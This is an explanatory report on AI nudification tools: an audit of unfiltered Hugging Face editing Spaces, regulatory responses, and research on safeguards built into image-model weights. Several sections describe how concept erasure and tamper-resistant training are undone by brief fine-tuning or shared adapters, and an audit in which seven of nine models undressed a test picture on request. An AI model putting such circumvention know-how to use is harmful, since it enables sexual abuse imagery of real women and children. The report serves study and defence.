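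Checking that a model depicts its uploader is more practical. A hub could ask the uploader for a live photograph and compare it with the adapter's output. But the hub would have to collect biometric data and pay for the checks, and Civitai cited biometric age checks as one reason for leaving Britain. Civitai is unlikely to build a similar system voluntarily for the few users who want to publish a model of themselves.

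## Moderation of files and hosted tools at Hugging Face

Universities and companies share all kinds of AI on Hugging Face, where 404 Media also found thousands of the models that Civitai had deleted. According to AI Forensics, a European non-profit, the site hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, along with 1.5 million Spaces, which are free demonstrations that run in a visitor's browser.

When someone downloads a model file, Hugging Face can record the download but can't see what the person does with the model afterwards. When someone runs a model in a Space, they send the photograph and the instruction to a server on Hugging Face's platform, which returns the finished picture. The server in effect makes the image, so someone could check both the request and the result there.

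Hugging Face has less control over a Space than xAI has over Grok, though, because users write the code for their Spaces. Some Spaces also pass requests to a model on another company's servers.

### What AI Forensics measured

The July 2026 audit had three parts. For the first, AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative tasks on 25 June. It then used a language model to search the source code of those that produce pictures or video for any check on what users submit or receive. Maggie Hassan, an American senator, wrote that nearly 500 Spaces were reviewed, in a letter to Hugging Face published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026).

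The researchers also tested the models behind the top nine image-editing Spaces in Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model the same software-generated picture of a clothed woman and a short, plain instruction to undress her, without trying to trick it.

To see what people ask for, they then set up their own image-editing Spaces and logged the requests for a week. These Spaces generated no images and showed every user an error message.

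| Finding | Result | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spaces whose code checked finished pictures or video | 3% (about 15) | Nearly 500 Spaces |
| Spaces whose code checked prompts or uploads | None | Nearly 500 Spaces |
| Models that undressed the woman in the test picture | 7 | 9 models |
| Requests that were sexual | 73% (about 790) | 1,081 requests |
| Sexual requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the upload | 83% (about 655) | About 790 sexual requests |
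| Women among the people in those uploads | 95% (about 620) | About 655 requests |
| Sexual requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% (about 53) | About 790 sexual requests |
| Requests that involved a recognisable person | 3.6% (about 39) | 1,081 requests |

The 3 per cent figure covers only filters in a Space's own code, so it would not count a model trained to refuse requests or a filter on another company's server. The language model could also have misread some of the code, as AI Forensics acknowledges. But the test of nine models suggests that safeguards outside a Space's code are uncommon, at least among the top-ranked editing tools. Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for all editing Spaces, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. However, visitors see these models first, so they are a sensible choice for testing how easily a newcomer could undress someone.

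Few Spaces had a filter, and most of those that did used the basic, free one that came with Stable Diffusion.

The 73 per cent figure is a share of requests, not of people. AI Forensics deliberately kept no record of accounts or internet addresses, so a few persistent users could have sent many of the 1,081 requests. The error message gave them a reason to reword a request and try again, and removing duplicates wouldn't catch the reworded versions.

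AI Forensics calls 73 per cent a lower bound because it didn't advertise its Spaces for sexual use. But the figure could be too high for established Spaces. People who want to remove a background have plenty of good tools to choose from, so they have less reason to try an unknown Space than people whose requests ChatGPT has refused. The figure is probably a fair guide to new editing Spaces without filters, but not to Hugging Face as a whole.

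Only 3.6 per cent of the requests involved a recognisable person, which fits the shift from celebrities to private people that came with editing models. AI Forensics couldn't tell how many of the other uploads showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

### The company's rules and its reply

Hugging Face's rules already forbid nudification. The policy text in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* restricts sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. The company can also moderate material outside its listed categories, and says that when it does, it holds "consent as a core value".

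Users can report a page that breaks Hugging Face's rules, and the company says it can restrict who may download a model or disable access altogether. A "Not For All Audiences" tag puts a warning in front of a page, but visitors can dismiss it with one click. The tag helps people who don't want to see sexual material, but it doesn't protect the woman in an uploaded photograph.

Much of the enforcement seems to start with a complaint. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Hugging Face staff member no-mad told the owner of one Space that several people had reported it. The staff member accepted that the owner may not control how people use the Space, but wrote that "as the provider of the service, you are responsible". The staff member also asked for guardrails and recommended not storing all the finished pictures. Deleting the pictures would leave less illegal material on the site, but people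 could still make and save new ones.

In 2025, the company gave a similar answer about models of celebrities. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a Hugging Face spokeswoman said that staff were always working to identify such content, and asked people to report what they found. She didn't say whether the company was itself searching for the models. Its executives had written earlier that responsibility for deepfake pornography "lies with society as a whole".

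After the 2026 audit, Hugging Face did not respond to many of WIRED's questions about its moderation. Some pages that promoted nudification services disappeared after the magazine got in touch, though WIRED couldn't establish whether its questions were the reason. According to Hassan's letter, the company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of editing tools and said it was working on this. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning results across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

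Hassan asked which technical limits had prevented this, how many Spaces the company had removed, and how someone could report a tool used on her photograph. She set a deadline of 20 August. In France, the High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026).

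#### Whether filtering is possible

Paul Bouchaud, the audit's lead researcher, told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily" filter what goes into and comes out of a Space. This probably isn't true of every Space, since users can write almost any program, but most of the popular ones share a common structure. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces, or about 46, used Gradio, a standard framework for building demos. Gradio lets other software send requests to a Space automatically.

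In August 2026 the two researchers used this to build a system that finds Spaces that can undress people in pictures. One program checks a Space's output for sexual content, and another compares the face in the output with the face in the original picture. The comparison is needed because a Space that returns a nude picture of an invented person hasn't undressed the person in the original.

They ran the system on Hugging Face and found several such Spaces, but they don't report how many, or how often the system was wrong. They acknowledge that the cut-off for a matching face is arbitrary. The system would miss degrading edits that leave a woman dressed, and fake pictures of celebrities made without an uploaded photograph.

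The system tests a Space in advance and doesn't check what users later send to it, so it doesn't disprove the company's statement about filtering the whole platform. But Hugging Face could instead use it to test the popular editing Spaces and require a filter only on those that fail. Because Hugging Face stores the code, it could also repeat the test whenever an author changes the code, although it wouldn't notice a change on an outside server.

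### Australia's demand for new terms

By the time of the audit, Hugging Face had already rewritten its terms after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns about compliance. eSafety announced the change in November 2025. Australians had downloaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it showing real children and survivors of abuse.

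Hugging Face's terms now require everyone with an account to take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their uploaded models to produce such material or pro-terror material. If the company learns that someone has broken this term, it must act, and eSafety can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

The wording of the new term closely follows an industry standard in force since December 2024. The standard obliges a "model distribution platform" to have terms requiring "appropriate steps" from uploaders, according to a section quoted in letters to the code-hosting company GitHub that eSafety (2026) later released. Hugging Face therefore agreed to what the standard already required. The term also doesn't cover fake nudes of adults, who appeared in most of the abusive requests that AI Forensics logged.

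Seven months after the announcement, AI Forensics found that none of the Spaces it sampled checked prompts or uploads, and that about 50 requests in one week targeted a minor. AI Forensics generated no images, so its audit doesn't prove that anyone broke the new term, but it suggests that placing a duty on people who upload models had done little to get filters added to Spaces.

Australian law has another category that fits those demonstrations better. In its fact sheet on the standard, eSafety (2024) defines a "high impact generative AI" service as one that lets users generate material without sufficient controls against extreme or illegal results, and its examples include some nudification apps. A Space that undresses people on request looks much more like such a service than like a library of files. It would then be unclear whether the Space's author or Hugging Face provides the service,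 which is also unsettled under the EU ban. In its announcement about Hugging Face, the regulator discusses only uploaded models and compares hubs to app stores.

### What a hub could change

A default filter on Spaces that edit photographs would have the most direct effect. AI Forensics received requests in 33 languages, so a list of banned English words would miss many of them. Checking the finished picture avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the language of the request.

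The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends heavily on how common abuse is. Suppose a filter stops 90 per cent of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of ordinary ones. AI Forensics logged about 655 requests that sexualised the person in the upload and 290 that weren't sexual at all. The filter would stop about 590 of the sexualising requests and wrongly block about six of the non-sexual ones. On a Space where 1 per cent of 10,000 requests are abusive, the same filter would stop 90 abusive requests and wrongly block 198 ordinary ones. The error rates are invented, but they illustrate why a filter makes much more sense for photo editors than for every Space that produces pictures.

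Some researchers would still need an exception. A medical team may work with pictures of bare skin, and a safety team has to see what a model does without a filter. Hugging Face could let them turn the filter off in a private Space under a verified account. This would take them some time and paperwork, but the public wouldn't be able to use the unfiltered version.

Limits on free computing are simpler to introduce. Hugging Face could require an account, cap the number of pictures per day or charge for image editing. A daily cap would hinder someone who makes pictures in bulk, but not a schoolboy who wants a single edited photograph of a classmate. Charging would deter more people like him, but it would also shut out students and researchers who can't afford a graphics card. Withdrawing free computing only from Spaces that fail a test would spare most of those students and researchers.

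Gated downloads require people to request access to a model before downloading it. This discourages casual users and leaves a record of who has the file, although an app operator can give a false name, and anyone approved can post a copy elsewhere. Gating also hinders ordinary research, because automated experiments stop when a program reaches a form, and some people won't want to give a stranger their details. It suits a specialised model with a few hundred plausible users better than a popular general one. It doesn't stop a Space from running the same model for anyone who visits.

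Notice and removal places little burden on researchers if they can appeal mistakes. It works when a page names its target or advertises undressing. But a fake nude usually doesn't show which Space produced it, so the woman in the picture often can't know what to report. Most of the tools in the audit were described as general image editors, so an ordinary visitor would have no reason to report them either.

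Matching uploads against the files of removed models would block exact copies but not new adapters. It would hardly affect legitimate work, apart from research on the banned models themselves, which could take place in a closed archive.

A hub can't safely test a suspicious new model file by making abuse images with it. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes inspecting the model's parameters and internal calculations instead, to see whether someone fine-tuned it on such images. The proposal still needs controlled experiments, so hubs can't rely on it yet.

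### Whether to judge a general tool by its worst use

Defenders of open-source hosting argue that a repository is not a nudification service, because Hugging Face doesn't build these tools or sell them for undressing people. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026) summarises the rest of their case: if a host were responsible for what its users do, GitHub and every cloud company would be too, so the safeguards belong in the models and the law.

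This argument is largely convincing for files. A general editing model has many harmless uses, and a host that only stores the model can't see how people use it. GitHub told eSafety in 2025 that it could not detect misuse "without serving models directly". A hub that removed every model someone had misused would soon have few good image models left.

The argument is weaker for files with a narrow purpose. Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that an AI model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. An adapter trained to reproduce one woman's face is much closer to content. GitHub bans projects designed for or promoting sexually explicit media of people without their consent, and it considers how a project is configured and marketed. A hub can apply such a rule without restricting general models because some people misuse them.

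Some general models are harder to defend. In its letters to GitHub, eSafety cited research indicating that people had used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make child sexual abuse material and that its training data had included such material. It asked what GitHub did once it became aware of misuse, which is when the standard requires "appropriate action". If any known misuse were grounds for removal, every popular image model could be taken down. The contaminated training data is a better reason to act against this model, because it is a fault in the model itself and doesn't depend on what users do. Removal would still deprive researchers of a common point of comparison for newer work.

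The phrase "worst use" doesn't fit hosted demonstrations, because it implies that abuse is unusual. About 61 per cent of all requests to AI Forensics' Spaces asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded image. Even if the true share on established Spaces is a tenth of that, abuse is common enough for a host to expect it. The host also can't say that the misuse happens out of its sight, as it can with a downloaded file.

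Cloud companies are a weak comparison for Hugging Face. They normally rent servers to paying customers who find their own audience, while Hugging Face ranks Spaces, helps visitors find them and provides some of the computing for free. GitHub is also a poor precedent. It told eSafety that its own service for trying out models offers only a small, curated selection, with content filters that users can't turn off.

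A selection that small would make Spaces much less useful, because researchers could no longer publish a working demonstration on the same day as a paper. A default filter on photo editors would still allow this. Researchers, and anyone else with a suitable computer, could also still download the model and run it without the filter.

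## Safeguards built into open weights

A filter on a hub's servers doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The only safeguards for those copies are in the weights themselves, and the developer has to put them there before release. Developers can leave nudity out of the training data, erase a finished model's ability to generate it, or train the model so that this ability is harder to restore through fine-tuning.

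None of this makes a model permanently unable to learn something, because anyone who has the weights can train them further. It can only make that more work. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, measure the work as the time an abuser needs to get a usable picture:

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q$$

Here $t_1$ is the time spent adapting the model, $t_2$ is the time to make and check one picture, and $Q$ is the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, $Q$ is the smallest $n$ for which $1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95$.

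A company that hosts its model can aim for a very large $Q$. With an open model, the abuser spends $t_1$ once and may then need only a few attempts per picture. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that adapting an open model, which now takes less than an hour, should take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch.

### Leaving nudity out of the training data

To filter a training set, a developer runs a detector over every picture, drops those that score above a chosen cut-off and trains the model on the rest. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in November 2022. Microsoft's page about version 2.1 gives the cut-off as an "unsafe" score of 0.1 and calls it conservative. If the score is a probability, the filter dropped even pictures that were 85 per cent likely to be harmless.

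Fortune (2022) reports that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, told users the company had to block either pictures of children or pornography. A model trained on both can combine them to produce CSAM, even if its training data contained none. Removing either from the training data would help prevent this, and ordinary users would presumably have missed pictures of children much more.

Many users were unhappy anyway. Creative Bloq quotes one who wanted the decision about explicit content left to users, and another who complained that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". The new version was also worse at imitating particular artists. According to The Decoder, Mostaque said the company had not removed their work and blamed a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image model can use.

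Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for explicit pictures and adapted models from three generations of Stable Diffusion.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First release | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Results for three explicit search terms | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 300,000 |
| Adapted models tagged as explicit | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
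| Explicit models per 100 other models | 49 | 20 | 69 |

The first two rows of counts make the filter look almost perfect, but the last row suggests a smaller effect. Version 2 had 186 explicit models, or 20 for every 100 others, which implies only about 930 others, compared with about 75,700 for version 1, so people rarely adapted version 2 for any purpose. If it had attracted as many harmless adaptations as version 1, the same ratio would give it about 15,000 explicit ones, still less than half of version 1's total.

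The filter was one reason the model was unpopular, so it partly explains the low totals too. But users also disliked the change in artists' styles, and they could keep using version 1. The comparison therefore can't show what they would have done if every available model had been filtered. They might have put much more effort into adding nudity back.

Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI resumed training on explicit images with SDXL, after the backlash against its filtering. The company's technical report doesn't say what the training data contained, so their inference rests mostly on how people used the model. If they are right, a developer that filters voluntarily can expect to lose users to one that doesn't. That is a decent argument for a rule that applies to all developers.

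#### A controlled test on image models

Creţu and colleagues avoided these complications by training their own models. They used the Stable Diffusion 1 design and two sets of captioned pictures, one of 2.3 million and one of 34.3 million. For each set, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after an automatic filter had removed pictures of children. They couldn't legally test for CSAM, so they tested whether the models could show a child wearing glasses, which also requires a model to combine two concepts.

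Filtering pictures of children out of training data was unreliable from the start. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94 per cent of the pictures of children in a test sample, but it also flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. In a training set of billions of images, a 6 per cent miss rate would leave millions of pictures of children.

The filtered models still had a 95 per cent chance of producing the test image within 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of a little over a fifth per attempt. After 16 minutes of fine-tuning, the model trained on the larger set needed no more attempts than its unfiltered counterpart, and the model trained on the smaller set needed one more. The children in the pictures still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models, so fine-tuning had not quite undone the filter.

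To test whether a perfect filter would do better, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen, because it first appeared in November 2022, after the model's release. No prompt they tried produced it. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. A model can therefore learn a concept quickly without any earlier knowledge of it, at least if the concept is as simple as a cartoon cat.

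Filtering also affected concepts that often appear alongside children, although a general measure of picture quality mostly did not change significantly. One filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds and more likely to produce a painting of a woman instead of a photograph. A nudity filter could have similar side effects on paintings, medical pictures or beach scenes.

Glasses are much simpler to add than sexual content, and the models were small, so the exact numbers don't apply to a commercial model. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be even less effective on larger datasets, because more of the unwanted pictures would get through.

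The researchers also tested whether filtering stops a model from learning a particular person's face. Using photographs of three child actors who became famous after the datasets were collected, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. The sample was tiny, and only five team members rated the pictures, but the result is unsurprising. A nudity filter leaves ordinary portraits in the training set, so it is even less likely to make a model bad at faces.

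#### Why language models did better

The best evidence for filtering training data comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The models did no worse on unrelated tests.

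The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted for 10,000 steps, or updates of the weights, while earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, or 34 card-hours, more than a hundred times as long as the run that undid the filter on image models.

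The results may differ because the models had to relearn different things. The biology test covered more than 800 questions on specialised facts, and learning one answer doesn't supply the others. An image model that can already draw people, skin and swimwear has much less to learn about nudity. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has run the two experiments on comparable terms. Kamachee and colleagues write that researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects fine-tuning in diffusion models.

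*Deep Ignorance* also found that the filtered models could answer the dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This weakness matters for pictures because the user of an editing model always uploads the victim's face. The model usually still has to generate the body, so a filter could help there. But a face-swap tool can receive a nude picture as well as the face, and then it needs to have learned very little about nudity.

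### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Retraining a large image model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a concept from an existing one. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the model until a prompt for the unwanted concept has the same effect as no prompt. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates a direct change to the layers that connect words with parts of the picture, and needs no training run.

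Both methods change the link between a prompt and a picture, but the model may still be able to draw the picture. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning models after each kind of erasure. After very little training, the models again produced high-quality images of the erased objects. The paper concludes that the methods often change only a model's surface behaviour.

An erased concept can also return when nobody is trying to bring it back. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the models on other material of the same general type. In one test they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of different celebrities. In another they erased violence, hate, harassment and self-harm. For four of the methods on version 1.4, the table gives the share of test pictures that showed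 the erased content.

| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Unsafe content, before | Unsafe content, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 32% | 88% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 28% | 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 65% | 67% |

UCE was the exception for celebrities, but it had removed so little unsafe content to begin with that its stability there has almost no value.

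A little geometry explains why harmless training can undo an erasure. Suppose erasure moved the weights along some direction $u$. A later fine-tuning step with gradient $g$ and step size $\eta$ moves them along the same direction by

$$-\eta\,(g \cdot u)$$

This is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular, which they rarely are, because pictures of one actor and pictures of another rely on many of the same weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear model, some of the erased concept must return whenever the directions overlap. Even a small overlap can bring back much of the concept if the error changes so slowly along that direction that training moves the weights a long way.

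#### Holding up against someone who wants the concept back

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a deliberate attempt to restore Van Gogh's style after six different erasures, using 100 steps of adapter training. With the paper's own method, CeFlune, the style was at first absent from 99 per cent of test pictures. That figure fell to 6.5 per cent after 50 steps and to zero after 100. Four other methods, including UCE, which had held up so well against accidental return, ended between 1.5 and 18.5 per cent. The paper suggests that quick recovery could be useful if somebody later changes their mind about an erasure. That is reasonable for an art style, but a safeguard against abuse should be hard to undo.

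One method, AdvUnlearn, still kept the style out of 72.5 per cent of pictures. But when another team used it to remove nudity, harmless fine-tuning raised the share of explicit pictures from 1.8 per cent to 29.8 per cent, not far below the original model's 36 per cent. That fine-tuning ran twice as long as in the style test and changed all the weights. A good result for one concept and one kind of training is evidently weak evidence about others.

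Even the starting figures may be too optimistic. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) found that, given the same ordinary prompt, a model with a concept erased can pass a test with one pattern of starting noise and fail with others. A developer who tests with only one pattern could release a model that fails without any tampering.

Better erasure would not be enough on its own. At best, it would leave a model equivalent to one never trained on the concept, and the Pokémon experiment shows that such a model can learn a new concept from 200 pictures. A lasting safeguard also has to make the model hard to train on the banned material.

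### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training tries to do this by rehearsing the attack. The developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\right]$$

The first term, $L_{\text{retain}}$, is the model's error on ordinary pictures, which should stay small. $A(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack that fine-tunes the model for a limited number of steps. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's error on banned pictures, so a high value means it draws them badly. It has a minus sign because the developer wants that error to stay high after the attack. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many simulated attacks, because the developer doesn't know which one will happen. $\lambda$ sets how much quality on ordinary pictures the developer will give up for resistance to attacks.

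If $A$ has 30 steps, the formula does not measure what happens after step 30. Training may find weights from which the model can never relearn the material, but weights that merely delay relearning until the simulation has ended earn the same reward. For illustration, suppose fine-tuning normally closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap to full ability at each step, and a defence cuts this to 0.5 per cent. After 30 steps, 86 per cent of the gap remains, compared with 21 per cent without the defence, so a developer who stopped testing there would think the defence had worked very well. After 500 steps, only 8 per cent remains even with the defence.

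The average also covers only the attacks that the developer simulated, and an attacker can try others, such as training different parts of the model or using different pictures.

#### What the experiments found

An early version, *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024), tested its defence by fine-tuning a protected copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on harmful pictures for 50 to 300 steps. The protected model produced fewer harmful images than an ordinary erased model did after the same number of steps. The method also makes the model lose some of its harmless abilities when someone trains it on banned material.

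*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) objects that this self-destruction can't distinguish malicious from legitimate training, and that the defence depends on the attack patterns its developer simulated. The paper instead proposes keeping the erasure perpendicular to the directions associated with ordinary concepts, so that ordinary fine-tuning shouldn't undo it. This requires no simulated attacks and takes about six minutes on a consumer graphics card, whereas Meta-Unlearning takes about two hours on a much larger one.

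The paper says its approach makes no assumptions about later fine-tuning, but that claim seems too strong. Keeping the erasure away from ordinary concepts should help prevent the erased material from returning by accident. However, training on the banned material itself will change the weights in other directions, including those the erasure changed.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, kept the simulated fine-tuning but varied it. Their method, ResAlign, penalises any increase in harmful output after simulated fine-tuning. Each simulation uses a random combination of data, training method and length, from 5 to 30 steps. The team then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 200 steps on two harmless image collections and counted how often risky prompts led to nudity.

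| Version of the model | Nudity before fine-tuning | After the first collection | After the second collection | Distance from real pictures (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 36.0% | Not reported | Not reported | 16.9 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.3 |
| LCFDSD-NG, an earlier defence | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 47.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.2 |

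ResAlign is clearly the best of these, and it reduces ordinary image quality only slightly. Nudity stayed rare in tests of up to 500 fine-tuning steps, far more than were simulated in training. Training a model to resist short simulated fine-tuning runs can therefore also make it resist longer real ones, although the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

The variety of the simulations seems to have mattered most. Without any simulation, the nudity rate after fine-tuning on the first collection was 22.7 per cent. Simulating one fixed setup lowered it only to 18.3 per cent. Varying the data reduced it to 3.2 per cent, and varying the training method as well gave the final 1.9 per cent. A model trained against a single simulated attack was thus barely protected against a slightly different one, which supports the criticism in *Projected Gradient Unlearning*.

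All of those figures come from fine-tuning on harmless data. When Li and colleagues added explicit pictures to the data, the models produced more nudity as the share of those pictures rose, although ResAlign still did better than the other methods. They consider perfect resilience against harmful data "inherently difficult-if not impossible", because an attacker can treat the banned material as a new subject and teach it to the model from scratch.

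The defended model could also still learn faces. In a test with photographs of people, it reproduced likenesses almost as well as the original, while nudity stayed at 0.5 per cent. Most users benefit from this, and blocking nudity but not likenesses is sensible because a clothed likeness is usually legal. But preventing fake nudes then depends entirely on the defence against nudity.

#### Damage to ordinary quality

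*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) found that IMMA, a method that also simulates fine-tuning, kept blocking an attacker, who got pure noise instead of a Van Gogh. But IMMA also made Stable Diffusion 1.5 considerably worse at harmless subjects and harder to fine-tune for them. Few people would choose such a model, so its safeguard would protect hardly anyone.

Their own method, GIFT, alternates between two kinds of training. One keeps the model good at safe pictures. The other raises its error on banned ones and pushes its internal signals for them towards random noise. The second part of that is necessary because a model can hide what it knows. If $x$ is the input, $z$ the signals inside the model and $y$ the finished picture, information theory gives

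$$I(x;z) \ge I(x;y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inside of the model holds at least as much information as the picture does, so a picture that reveals nothing is no proof that the inside is empty. Fine-tuning can then reconnect whatever is left.

A model that had Van Gogh's style erased with ESD relearned it by step 100 of fine-tuning, while GIFT blocked the style completely until about step 600. After that, the GIFT model mostly copied its training pictures and couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. If the same happened with nudity, an attacker would get back roughly the pictures they had put in, which is much less useful than a model that can undress anyone. Kamachee and colleagues report that GIFT resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit content.

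These budgets are still small. The fine-tuning run by Creţu and colleagues took 16 minutes for 5,000 steps. At that pace, 2,500 steps would take eight minutes and 500 would take less than two. The comparison is rough because the runs used different settings, but a defence would have to last hundreds of times longer before computing time alone deterred someone who owns a suitable graphics card. Failed attempts and the skill needed to diagnose them are probably a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the computing, but none of these experiments measured them.

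Most of this work also used Stable Diffusion models from 2022 and 2023, which make pictures from text. The newer editing models are the bigger problem for private people. The same methods might work on the newer models, but good results on the older ones are weak evidence of that.

### What developers of video models have done

Few developers seem to use any of these methods. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular families of open video models and asked all ten developers for more information. None of the reports mentioned erasure, tamper-resistant training or a staged release, in which a developer first offers a model on its own servers, watches how people misuse it and fixes what it can before publishing the weights. Only one developer replied, and it gave no details of the filtering and testing it said it had done.

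The researchers also compared each family's share of search results in ordinary and explicit Reddit communities. The results are hard to interpret, as four of the ten families show.

| Model family | Share of ordinary results | Share of explicit results | Safeguards in the report or licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba's video models | 16% | 40% | One sentence on filtering explicit training data |
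| Stability AI's video model | 24% | 46% | Licence forbids non-consensual intimate images |
| Nvidia's Cosmos | 6% | 0.1% | Tests for sexual content, and a licence ban |
| Genmo's Mochi 1 | 4% | 0.2% | None |

Alibaba's and Stability AI's models account for about 86 per cent of the explicit results but 40 per cent of the ordinary ones. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who release capable models without adequate safeguards foreseeably contribute to abuse. That conclusion about responsibility is persuasive, but the figures are much weaker evidence that particular safeguards reduce abuse.

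Mochi 1 had no reported safeguards and hardly any explicit use. Cosmos had the most thorough tests, but Nvidia designed it for robotics, so it probably attracted a different audience. Its advantage nearly disappeared on Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models, where it had 3.7 per cent of the ordinary results and 3.0 per cent of the explicit ones. A model's quality and how easily people can adapt it may explain its explicit use better than anything in its developer's report.

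It is still fairly clear that a licence ban does very little on its own, and that a developer's statement about filtering is no evidence that the filter worked well. The model with the largest share of explicit results on Reddit had one of the most detailed licence bans. Alibaba's report says the company scored and filtered all its training data, but gives neither the threshold nor a test of the result.

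A better report would include the results of trying to fine-tune the model for explicit content before release. None of the ten developers mentions such a test, which would cost a large company very little compared with training the model. Developers may soon have a stronger reason to run one. Since 2025, an Arkansas law has let the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image tool used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

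### Who a partial safeguard would stop

Safeguards in new models don't affect the models people already have. Kamachee and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still commonly use models trained on the original. The open editing model that accepted every harmful request in the test by Yang and colleagues will also remain available. A new safeguard matters only if the new model is so much better that abusers prefer it to the old one.

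People can share the work of defeating a safeguard. If someone spends 20 hours restoring a protected model's ability to generate nudity and 10,000 people download the resulting adapter, the work averages about seven seconds per person. This is the main weakness of measuring a safeguard's resistance by the time one attacker needs. How easily other people can find the adapter matters more than how long the first attacker takes to make it.

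The safeguard therefore depends on model hubs to remove adapters that undo it, but it also makes those adapters easier to remove. An adapter that only restores nudity to a protected model has a much more obvious purpose than a general editing model. This would also make it easier for a British prosecutor to show its maker's intent. A safeguard that a skilled person can defeat in an afternoon is therefore still useful if that person has to publish an incriminating file to share the workaround.

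Kamachee and colleagues think the first widely available tools set habits that later developers follow, so safeguards still matter when unsafe models already exist. They also extend their argument about friction to safeguards inside models, which they think make misuse harder for unskilled teenagers.

However, a schoolboy who uses a nudification app never handles the model's weights. The app's operator does, and has the technical skill and financial motive to get around a safeguard, as well as the option of using an older model. If loading an adapter once lets the operator serve a million customers, the safeguard adds no effort for any of them. At most, they get a somewhat worse picture because the operator has to use an older model or a damaged new one. Lower quality may put off some paying customers, but a crude fake can still humiliate the girl it shows.

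The argument is much stronger for people who offer image tools without meaning to offer nudification. This probably includes many of the people behind the Hugging Face demonstrations and face-swap apps that researchers tested. They generally use a model without modifying it, so if the model were bad at generating nudity, most of their tools would be too. A schoolboy who came across one of these tools would then have to look for another whose operator had deliberately removed the safeguard, and a ban on nudification services is aimed at those operators.
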